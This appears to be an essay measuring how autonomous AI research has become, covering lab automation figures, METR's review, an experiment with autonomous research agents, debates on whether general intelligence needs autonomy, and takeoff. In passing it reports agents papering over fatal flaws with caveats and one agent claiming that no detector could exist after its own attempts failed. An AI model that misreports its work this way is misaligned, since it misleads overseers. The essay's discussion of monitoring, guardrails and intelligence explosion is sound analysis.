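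The judge should also record the cost of each gain, including failed attempts and people's time. If the first four points cost $1 million and the next four cost $3 million, improvement is getting more expensive even though the chart of scores is a straight line. A useful comparison is what the same money would have achieved without recursion, for instance by letting the original system make more attempts and keeping the best.

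Chojecki separates an agent's own contribution from other causes by comparing the agent with an unchanged copy. In his example, an agent adds a new search index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The index gets credit for only 0.04 of the 0.06 gain. Removing the index should make that 0.04 disappear, and if it doesn't, something else was responsible.

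*MetaRSI / RSI2* says that a self-improvement result needs two numbers, one for what the system amplified and one for what it imported. Imports include better models, new data and decisions by people. An expert interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. That decision should also count as an import.

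## How much AI research now runs without people

AI companies publish figures on how much work AI does while their researchers are still involved. These figures don't measure how much the models would finish alone, and the companies don't test that by removing the researchers.

Suppose each experiment at a laboratory takes ten hours of work. A researcher spends one hour deciding what to test, and AI agents spend nine hours writing the code, running it and analysing the results, so AI does 90% of the work. If she leaves, the agents finish the experiments she has set and then stop, because none of them can decide what to test next. Output then falls to zero, so the loss in the removal test is 100%, the same as when she did all ten hours herself. The agents have made her about ten times as productive, but the laboratory still depends on her as much as it did before.

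If she had spent her hour tidying up the agents' reports, AI's share would still be 90%, but removing her would have made little difference to the laboratory. The share of work depends on how long the human part takes and doesn't show whether anything else could do it, which is what the removal test measures.

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and automation index (September 2026), and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

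| Figure | What it counts | Who or what did the rating | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Lines added to the production code | Software that traces where each line came from | Set goals, directed the work, reviewed the code |
| Anthropic: training code runs about 52 times faster (April 2026) | Running time of one small training program | A timer and fixed correctness checks | Supplied the program, the goal and the checks |
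| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development (August 2026) | How automated each of 378 kinds of task is | Claude, with a check against staff ratings | Made the request, approved the result |
| OpenAI: success on researchers' tasks (to July 2026) | Tasks completed, grouped by how long they would take a person | An AI classifier | Chose the tasks, often stepped in, judged the results |

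### Anthropic's code

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. The later figure of over 80% understates the machine-written share, because the tracing software misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code is machine-made too. But the figure doesn't measure how much people decide. An engineer who rejects Claude's first design and asks for another has changed the product without writing any code.

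The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives a reason in a post whose conclusions, he says, some of his colleagues dispute. Faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. For example, if coding takes half the time on every project and the other half can't shrink, instant code would at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code they need. Most of an eightfold rise would then have to be code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. Some of the added code clearly is of this kind, such as the exploratory tools and long-postponed tidying that Anthropic mentions, along with over 800 fixes in one month that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person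 four years.

The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real training speed-up, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. People set up the test, but Claude needs no help during it.

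Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. In Cotra's terms this looks like parity on a single problem, since the AIs alone outdid the people alone. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

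### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which split AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At level 0, no AI is involved. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, devise, build and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involvement.

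Claude led less than 1% of the work in the index in February 2026. According to the website Globaia, the monthly figures from March to August were 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any measured area. So none of the work in the index would have continued if people had stopped making requests and approving results.

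Some of this research may be able to run without people, even if people are still involved in it. Epoch AI's ratings describe how people usually do the work, not the most that AI could do, and some of the people who approve Claude's results may add nothing. The rise from 1% to 26% could reflect growing trust in AI as well as its growing ability.

Claude made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Globaia reports that Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude therefore seems to apply the scale at least as consistently as people do, but the scale is vague. The 97% is less reassuring because the headline figure depends on distinguishing "collaborates" from "leads", which are one level apart. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude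 now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Relying on written records may skew the ratings further, since they capture everything an agent does but miss ideas that researchers never write down.

The tasks people still do resemble those in the researcher's one hour. In Epoch AI's ratings, as Globaia summarises them, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code. Choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release are at level 1, where AI helps people think but people decide.

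Anthropic's monitoring figures show why a count of interventions would be a misleading measure of autonomy. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. They made over a billion decisions that month, and the software that checks each action in advance blocked about one in 47,000. The rest went ahead, nearly all without anyone looking at them. But the agents were working on what Anthropic's staff had asked for, so the low rate of intervention doesn't mean the system was almost perfectly autonomous.

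### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition requires only weak autonomy. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

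In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, or about three-quarters of the combined total. Very little of the text they produced was high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the increase wasn't all due to AI, because the company also had much more computing power by August.

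The most informative figure is that, in the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This puts rough limits on the result of a small removal test in which people still assign the tasks but can't help once an agent has started. The agents would lose none of these successes if no intervention was essential, and more than half if every intervention was. The actual loss is presumably between these limits, but OpenAI's data can't narrow the range without runs in which nobody was allowed to intervene.

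Success rates generally rose from January to July, but OpenAI included only tasks where the classifier that judged success found a clear outcome. The omitted tasks probably include many of the open-ended ones, where an agent is most likely to need help.

Companies could collect better evidence by tracking how researchers divide their time, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of that time and become the bottleneck. Time records would at least show which human contributions to remove next in a test.

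### Two research questions, no researchers

An independent experiment removed people from much more of the process. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted away from the model's assumptions. An agent couldn't look up the answers because they weren't online.

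An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, paid computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the results as they would any submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

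The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early attempts, but the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several detectors that failed, then argued that no such detector could exist. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

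People chose the research questions but did not intervene in the research itself. They did fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a rewrite because the first versions were unreadable.

The result of the removal test here depends on which output is counted. If it is finished papers, the loss from removing the researchers is 0%, because the agents produced two out of two. The loss is 100% if only papers that an expert would accept are counted, assuming the originals were good enough.

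Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have favoured their own approach. The agents weren't allowed to give up, which may have led one to write up a failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. In a second run of the table question, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own harness, found more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It also had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days.

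### Judging one's own research

The agents could ask for a review at any time from a copy that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later identified, including the hand-picked data. In the terms used earlier for self-correction, the agents noticed and located their errors but didn't repair them.

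One reason is that the reviewer listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. When a criticism undermined the whole design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. When an outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

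Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the self-reviews, because a reliable AI judge of research could help train better AI researchers. But they can't tell whether this one was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

The agents' poor judgment would do more harm the longer they worked without people, because they could keep producing papers like these two.

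Anthropic got a more encouraging result when it tested models' research judgment. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This sample favored the models, since Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

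If those two rates held generally, a model would have to face the first kind of moment more than two-thirds of the time for its suggestions to beat the researcher's overall. Such moments are presumably less common than that. The result suggests that Claude would be useful for a second opinion, but a researcher would still have to make the initial judgment.

The judge in that experiment at least knew the outcome. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Again, a Claude model decided which sessions succeeded. Such a judge may be generous, since the self-reviews in the two-paper experiment were mild, but consistent leniency wouldn't easily explain so large a rise.

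### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. METR had better access, and from 12 August to 29 October 2026 it examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published its findings on 5 November.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, 1.9 times the old rate. Including other companies' models lowers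 the ratio to 1.4. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, given in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and one of about 1.7 times, given in the document for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

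All these numbers concern the loss from removing AI, the other half of Cotra's comparison. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI alone has sped up progress by about 1.7 times. If so, going back to the AI of the earlier period would cut the pace of progress by about 41% (1 − 1/1.7). Losing AI altogether would cut it by more, since the earlier models already helped somewhat.

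For Anthropic to have reached parity, losing all its researchers would have to hurt its AI research less than losing its AIs. That is very unlikely, because METR also concluded that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. It is harder to say whether AI research at Anthropic has reached adequacy, where AIs alone would make at least some progress. Agents that can beat two researchers on a well-posed problem might continue making some progress for a while, particularly if the researchers left behind a long list of such problems.

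Staff impressions are a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

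METR also found "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Outsiders can't check how strong these signs are, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two plausible reasons for the redactions: the details were commercially sensitive, and they could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes, so investors as well as safety researchers have an interest in what was redacted.

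## Does general intelligence require full autonomy?

If general intelligence requires full autonomy, none of the systems that now speed up AI research can be generally intelligent, however good their work, because people still tell them what to do. "Require" can mean three things here. Full autonomy could be part of the definition of general intelligence, as being unmarried is part of the definition of a bachelor. It could be needed in practice, as an airline pilot needs good eyesight to read instruments. Or it could only be usual evidence of general intelligence, as a large vocabulary is usual evidence that someone reads a lot, even though some people who read a lot don't have one. Arguments that general intelligence requires full autonomy often support a weaker meaning than their defenders need.

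Full autonomy has four parts: self-direction, self-correction, self-maintenance and self-improvement. General intelligence requires full autonomy only if it requires all four, and an argument that it requires one may not apply to the others.

### No person is fully autonomous

In its strict form, the claim conflicts with what we already believe about people:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. No person lives without instruction, correction and upkeep from others.
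3. So general intelligence doesn't require full autonomy.

Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, to argue that a general intelligence needn't be able to move. His case also shows that it needn't maintain itself, since he relied on equipment that other people built and repaired, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, objects that Hawking had a body and directed his own life, so he was nothing like a brain in a vat. That is a good reason not to use Hawking as an example of intelligence without self-direction, but it doesn't affect the point about maintenance.

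Someone who thinks general intelligence requires full autonomy could answer that we should compare AI with humanity as a whole. Nobody outside humanity instructs, corrects or maintains it, and humanity has raised its own abilities through writing, schools and science. AI that depends on humanity lacks this independence, but so does every individual person, and AGI only has to match individual people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies a collective standard to superintelligence, which it describes as more capable than large organisations of people.

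The strict claim that general intelligence requires full autonomy therefore fails. Most of its defenders care less about whether a system can repair and power itself than about whether it has its own goals and thoughts, and their arguments should be considered separately.

### Forming new goals

Conner describes one such argument, while stressing that he isn't an expert:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly.
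2. Language models can't do this.
3. So language models aren't generally intelligent.

He considers this a reasonable position that Chen and colleagues dismissed too quickly. The second premise is less certain than it was, because agents left without a task have invented activities and kept them up for hours. But it is unclear whether they can judge which activities are worthwhile.

The first premise combines the ability to recognize what matters with the ability to act on it without instruction. Suppose a plumber who has come to fix a tap smells gas. If she shuts off the supply, she has formed a new goal in a new situation. If she tells the customer and waits for an answer, she has taken less initiative but understood the situation just as well. We would doubt her intelligence only if she smelled the gas and saw no reason to mention it. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, an essay on measuring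 intelligence, similarly holds that intelligent agents must be able to discover what matters. That seems right, but a system can do so and leave the decision to someone else.

Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, argue from illness:

1. People and animals with reduced autonomy may lose interest in activities, fail to finish tasks or make involuntary movements.
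2. So a complete absence of autonomy is incompatible with general intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Poor eyesight causes many difficulties, yet blind people are generally intelligent. Kugele and Franklin also use "autonomy" in a weak sense, to mean acting in pursuit of one's own agenda. They count an ordinary reinforcement-learning program as autonomous even though engineers choose what earns it a reward. So even if their conclusion is true, it supports requiring autonomy only in this weak sense, and gives no reason to think that a system must choose its final goals.

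Some brain injuries provide a better test, because they remove initiative and may leave other abilities intact. People with a syndrome called loss of psychic self-activation hardly speak or act unless someone prompts them. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a 26-year-old man who developed it after a cardiac arrest. He started nothing by himself and, when asked, said his mind was completely empty. Fifteen months after the injury, he scored 99 on Raven's matrices, a picture-based reasoning test with an average score of 100. By 36 months, his loss of drive had improved by about 75%, and his reasoning score was 92.

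His memory and planning were poor at both times, so he had lost more than initiative. But his drive returned and those abilities did not, which suggests that initiative and ability depend on partly separate systems. Riveros and colleagues cite another patient who lost self-activation without the problems of planning and control that often accompany this loss. The evidence is limited because such cases are very rare and the first man's injury was diffuse.

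Initiative may be necessary in practice for a human mind to develop. These patients acquired their intelligence earlier, when they had normal drive, and a child who never started anything might never learn much. But that wouldn't make initiative part of what intelligence is, and a language model acquires its abilities differently, from text written by people with plenty of initiative.

The patients also show that "self-direction" can mean either having goals or starting to act on them. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, people with a related condition, adynamia, often know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin. They have their own goals but still need a prompt. A chatbot that waits for a prompt might lack goals, or it might lack only a way to start, and we can't tell which from its silence.

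### Staying on course for months

A more practical argument starts from the length of real work:

1. An AGI could do long jobs, such as running a project for a year.
2. Long jobs require a system to hold on to a goal, remember what serves it and change its plans.
3. So an AGI must be autonomous.

In *autonomy the missing agi ingredient* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist used "autonomy" to mean a group of abilities that included keeping or forgetting information over long periods as the system's goals require. Models of the time learned from a fixed set of data and then stopped learning. Their developers neither trained them for these abilities nor had good tests of them, so nostalgebraist thought calling the lack of autonomy a flaw was almost a category mistake.

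In the comments under the post, one reader suggested tests for an AI: writing a long novel or a complex program good enough to earn money, or making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Another thought autonomy would be trivial to add once a model was truly intelligent, much as it is easy to tell a chatbot today's date.

Later developments give some support to both sides. Agents now keep notes between sessions and carry out software projects that would take a person months. Genewein and colleagues mention that agents converted Bun, a programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. People chose these jobs, so the agents did not need full autonomy. But adding autonomy has not been trivial. Small changes to a harness's memory greatly altered scores on ARC-AGI-3, and the agents in the two-paper experiment abandoned promising research ideas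 within hours.

The second premise is therefore true, but it supports requiring only weak autonomy, self-correction and a good memory, not the ability to choose a final goal, repair servers or build a successor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that complex real-world tasks turn tools into agents, because such tasks require a system to adapt under uncertainty. Its definition of agency covers a chess program that steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, even though such a program will never choose to play anything else.

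A person could also keep the system's notes and remind it of the goal each morning. This would be slow and expensive, and impossible if the work needed thousands of decisions an hour. Some tasks therefore require this kind of autonomy in practice, and people will reasonably expect an AGI to have it. But if the helper only carries messages and reads back the system's own notes, the system still does all the thinking.

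### Whose intelligence is it?

Some critics think that however much a machine can do, the credit belongs to the people behind it. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, ties this to life:

1. A tool has only the intelligence of whoever designed it or uses it.
2. Anything that doesn't act on its own behalf, as an organism does to keep itself alive, is a tool.
3. So an AI that isn't an artificial organism has no intelligence of its own.

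Bruiger defends the second premise by arguing that things matter to an organism because it could die. Biologists call an organism autopoietic, meaning that its main product is itself. If he is right, self-maintenance and self-direction are both necessary. However, his organisms depend precariously on their surroundings, and he thinks anything matters to them only because of this dependence. His argument therefore implies that an AI needs something to lose, which is hard to reconcile with the view that an AGI should need nothing from anyone.

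The first premise holds for a hammer but not for a system that can do what its makers can't. A strong chess engine, for example, beats its own programmers. Genewein and colleagues list a proposed computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. If the proof holds up, it is hard to see how finding it was an exercise of the makers' intelligence, since they had no proof to build into the system.

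Bruiger could reply that models are skilled at using concepts, but that people supplied those concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss a thought experiment that supports him, in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but with the content restricted to science from before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation.

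People are also limited by the concepts they inherit. A clever person born before Newton wouldn't have reached general relativity either, and Genewein and colleagues note that our present understanding took a society-wide effort over millennia. They suggest that this limit might keep a single AI at the level of AGI, short of superintelligence. A system can therefore rely on inherited concepts and still be generally intelligent, even if those concepts limit what it can discover.

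*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems are tools because their intentions come from outside, and their makers or operators adjust them when they fail to serve their purpose. Those people are therefore responsible for them. This is persuasive about responsibility, but it doesn't show that serving someone else's purpose makes a system less intelligent. A ghostwriter serves a client's purpose and rewrites chapters on demand, but that doesn't make the ghostwriter less intelligent than the client. The argument also applies only "as long as there is no AGI", so it can't help decide what an AGI would need.

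*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody keeps authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. If one AI builds another with a fixed goal and gives up all control, the new one is autonomous from its first step. By that definition, someone could also make a system autonomous by cancelling the contract that gave them authority over it, without changing the system itself. The definition suits questions of law and control, but this kind of autonomy would be a poor condition for intelligence, because a system can gain it without becoming more intelligent.

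### The hungry person and the apple robot

Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, a philosophy thesis, has a more careful version of the argument from credit. It compares Person A, who feels hungry, sees an apple and decides to eat it, with Robot A, which finds and processes apples because engineers programmed it to. The two may behave identically. But Person A noticed the problem, had a reason to solve it and worked out how, while the robot's designers fixed what counts as a problem and how to solve it. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

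1. The only general intelligence that everyone recognises is that of people and other animals.
2. They find and solve problems through processes that are their own, with the help of experiences such as hunger.
3. So an AGI should also be self-sufficient in its thinking, and engineers should reproduce what those experiences do.

"Self-sufficient" here does not refer to a machine's power supply. Kyambadde's opening example is Tik-Tok, the clockwork man in the Oz books, who stops unless someone winds him up. Kyambadde notes this but objects instead to the idea that a machine without feelings could think like a person.

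The comparison is convincing for a robot whose engineers wrote every rule. It is less convincing for a system that learned most of what it does, because its designers didn't prescribe its solutions to problems they had never seen. A modern agent falls somewhere between Robot A and Person A, since it may work out the method alone while someone else supplies the motive.

Inferring the third premise from the first is also risky because we have only one kind of example. All recognised general intelligences sleep and are made of cells, but we don't conclude that an AGI must sleep or be made of cells. Kyambadde has a reason for singling out experience, since hunger and pleasure do seem to guide what animals learn and choose. Kyambadde accepts that general intelligence without any counterpart to these states might be possible, but calls trying to build it "a metaphysical leap of faith". That is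 a claim about which approach engineers should pursue. It implies only that cognitive self-sufficiency usually accompanies general intelligence, not that general intelligence requires it.

### The oracle that answers only when asked

The main argument on the other side comes from Chen and colleagues, who compare language models with the Oracle of Delphi:

1. A system that gave accurate answers to questions, but only when someone asked, could be intelligent.
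2. Such a system wouldn't set goals or start anything unprompted.
3. So intelligence doesn't require autonomy.

They add that people tend to equate intelligence with autonomy because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner objects that this explains why people might equate them but doesn't show that they are wrong to. He also suspects that the argument shifts from "intelligence" to "general intelligence". Another commenter, Daniel Story, raises a similar objection about bodies. He argues that if AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, a disembodied alien that can't control a body might be highly intelligent and still not qualify.

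We can repair the argument by requiring more of the oracle. Suppose it can answer any question as well as a capable person could, including "What should I work on next?" and "Is this goal still worth pursuing?" To answer these well in an unfamiliar situation, it has to be able to form new goals and judge old ones. It then has the ability that Conner requires, although it never applies that ability to itself. Suppose we then add a simple program that queries the oracle about what to do, carries out the answer, reports the result and repeats the cycle. Together they would pursue goals for as long as the program ran. The program contributes no ideas, so it would be odd to say that adding it made the system generally intelligent.

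*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can be agentic within a single query by splitting up a goal, evaluating partial results, revising its plan and deciding when to stop. An oracle would probably have to do some of this to answer a hard question. So the system described in the repaired argument still has weak autonomy, and perhaps self-correction, while it answers each question.

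*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally. A program that runs calculations in the background all year has high autonomy but little agency. The oracle is nearly the opposite, since it may plan very well for an hour and then wait.

Other objections to Chen and colleagues would apply even to a fully autonomous system. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we know language models work by statistically predicting text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need to suppose intelligence. If he is right, giving a model robots, power stations and goals of its own would be no reason to call it intelligent, because the same mechanism would still explain what it did. Similarly, connecting the look-up table from the earlier debate to a robot that acted on its stored answers forever would make it autonomous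 but no more intelligent.

### A scientist without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to build something like the oracle on purpose. They fear that capable agents could pursue goals that conflict with ours, so they want an AI that understands the world and doesn't try to change it. They call it Scientist AI. It has two parts:

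1. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and keeps track of how uncertain each one is.
2. An inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

Bengio and colleagues think an AI system can use probabilities to decide which experiment to run, a choice that seems to require initiative. Suppose two theories of why a crop is failing are equally likely. Under both theories, soil test A has a 70% chance of being positive, so its result wouldn't help us tell which is true. Test B has a 90% chance of being positive under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, so whatever the result, one theory will end up with a probability of 90%. The system can recommend test B by calculating how much each test would reduce its uncertainty, without having the goal of saving the crop.

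An AI's answers can also influence the events they predict. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election might help cause her defeat, and a system trained to forecast accurately could learn to choose forecasts that make themselves come true. To prevent this, Scientist AI would make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Its training would also have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so that more computing power would bring its predictions closer to them.

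The proposal describes in detail how an AI could gain advanced understanding without having goals. It is a research plan, though, so it can't prove that such a system would work or reach human level. Bengio and colleagues also concede that many human tasks require agency. Whether Scientist AI would be an AGI therefore depends on how we count those tasks. In a negotiation, it could estimate how the other side would respond to each offer, and a person could choose which offer to make. The AI would have done most of the thinking, so we could fairly count the task as within its abilities. But a person couldn't respond fast enough to a computer attack that unfolds in seconds, so agency would be necessary there in practice.

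They would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if the risk was acceptable. Scientist AI's understanding could thus serve either a person or an agent.

### The four properties, one at a time

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not another. Autonomy also combines several properties, and the arguments so far support different answers about whether general intelligence requires each one.

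| Property | Necessary by definition? | Necessary in practice? | Usual evidence of general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Choosing means, probably; choosing final goals, no | When nobody is available to set goals | Yes in people; weaker in models, where a prompt can produce it |
| Self-correction | Some ability to check one's own reasoning, probably; never needing a person's correction, no | For long tasks without a reviewer | Yes, especially with unfamiliar errors |
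| Self-maintenance | No | Where people can't or won't do the upkeep | No, since very simple organisms do it |
| Self-improvement | Learning, on some views; building better successors, no | When the work keeps changing | Learning across many fields, yes; improving at one game, no |

Self-improvement has the best case for being part of the definition of general intelligence. Kugele and Franklin quote an older view, from Voss, that general intelligence is marked by the ability to acquire and improve skills, and that already having many skills is not enough. This view is appealing because a system that could never learn would fail as soon as the world changed. But it requires only learning, with or without a teacher, and a student who needs teachers is still intelligent. It doesn't require a system to design a better version of itself, which no person has done.

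Even learning may not be necessary for general intelligence. Someone whose brain injury prevents new long-term memories can still hold a conversation, reason about an unfamiliar problem and make a joke. We would say that the injury has damaged an important part of that person's intelligence, but few of us would say that the person no longer has general intelligence. A model with fixed weights may be similar, provided that it can work with new information in its context.

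The table also shows why people are drawn to the claim that general intelligence requires full autonomy. In people, initiative, learning and the ability to catch mistakes come with general intelligence, so it is reasonable to suspect that a machine without them lacks general intelligence too. Their absence should prompt a closer look at what the machine can do, but it doesn't prove that the suspicion is right.

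### Is full autonomy enough?

Full autonomy is not sufficient for general intelligence. Bacteria need nothing from people, they repair copying errors in their DNA, and their lineages can evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they can do only a tiny fraction of what a generally intelligent system could.

A defender of the test might say that bacteria aren't autonomous in the relevant sense. An individual bacterium doesn't improve much, since most improvement happens over generations, and it has no goals to reconsider. We could respond by requiring a fully autonomous system to revise its goals for good reasons, as Totschnig's ideal agent would. With that requirement, full autonomy would come much closer to guaranteeing general intelligence, but only because understanding reasons already requires a good deal of general intelligence.

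Survival requires much less than general intelligence. Bruiger observes that every living species is smart enough for its niche. In stable conditions, evolution favours reliable fixed habits, because general intelligence needs a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. General intelligence should be an advantage mainly where conditions keep changing. Kugele and Franklin don't treat autonomy as sufficient for general intelligence either. They also require an agent to be able to think about things beyond its immediate surroundings and to connect its internal symbols with what they stand for.

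Cotra's self-sufficient AI is a harder case than bacteria, because systems that ran mines, power stations and chip factories without people would need so many skills that we would be right to suspect general intelligence. But the evidence would be the range of their work rather than their independence. Independence would prove little if thousands of narrow machines each did one job and the whole chain kept running only while nothing unexpected happened.

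A judge could tell a generally intelligent system from a collection of narrow machines by changing the niche. If the usual copper ore ran out, the narrow machines would keep digging in the empty mine or stop. A generally intelligent system might find another deposit, redesign its cables to use aluminium, or find a way to use fewer of them.

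## Is full autonomy a sign that takeoff has begun?

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom placed the turning point before full autonomy, at what he called the crossover, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. People might still do 40% of that work, so a system at the crossover could be far from full autonomy.

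Neither argument requires an AI that repairs power stations or chooses its final goals. The intelligence explosion that Good described could still happen if people ran the electricity grid and told an AI to build the best successor it could. The claim that full autonomy marks the start of takeoff is therefore most plausible when it is limited to AI research. Even then, its supporters have to explain why progress would depend on whether the last few people leave the research.

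### Why the last human share could matter

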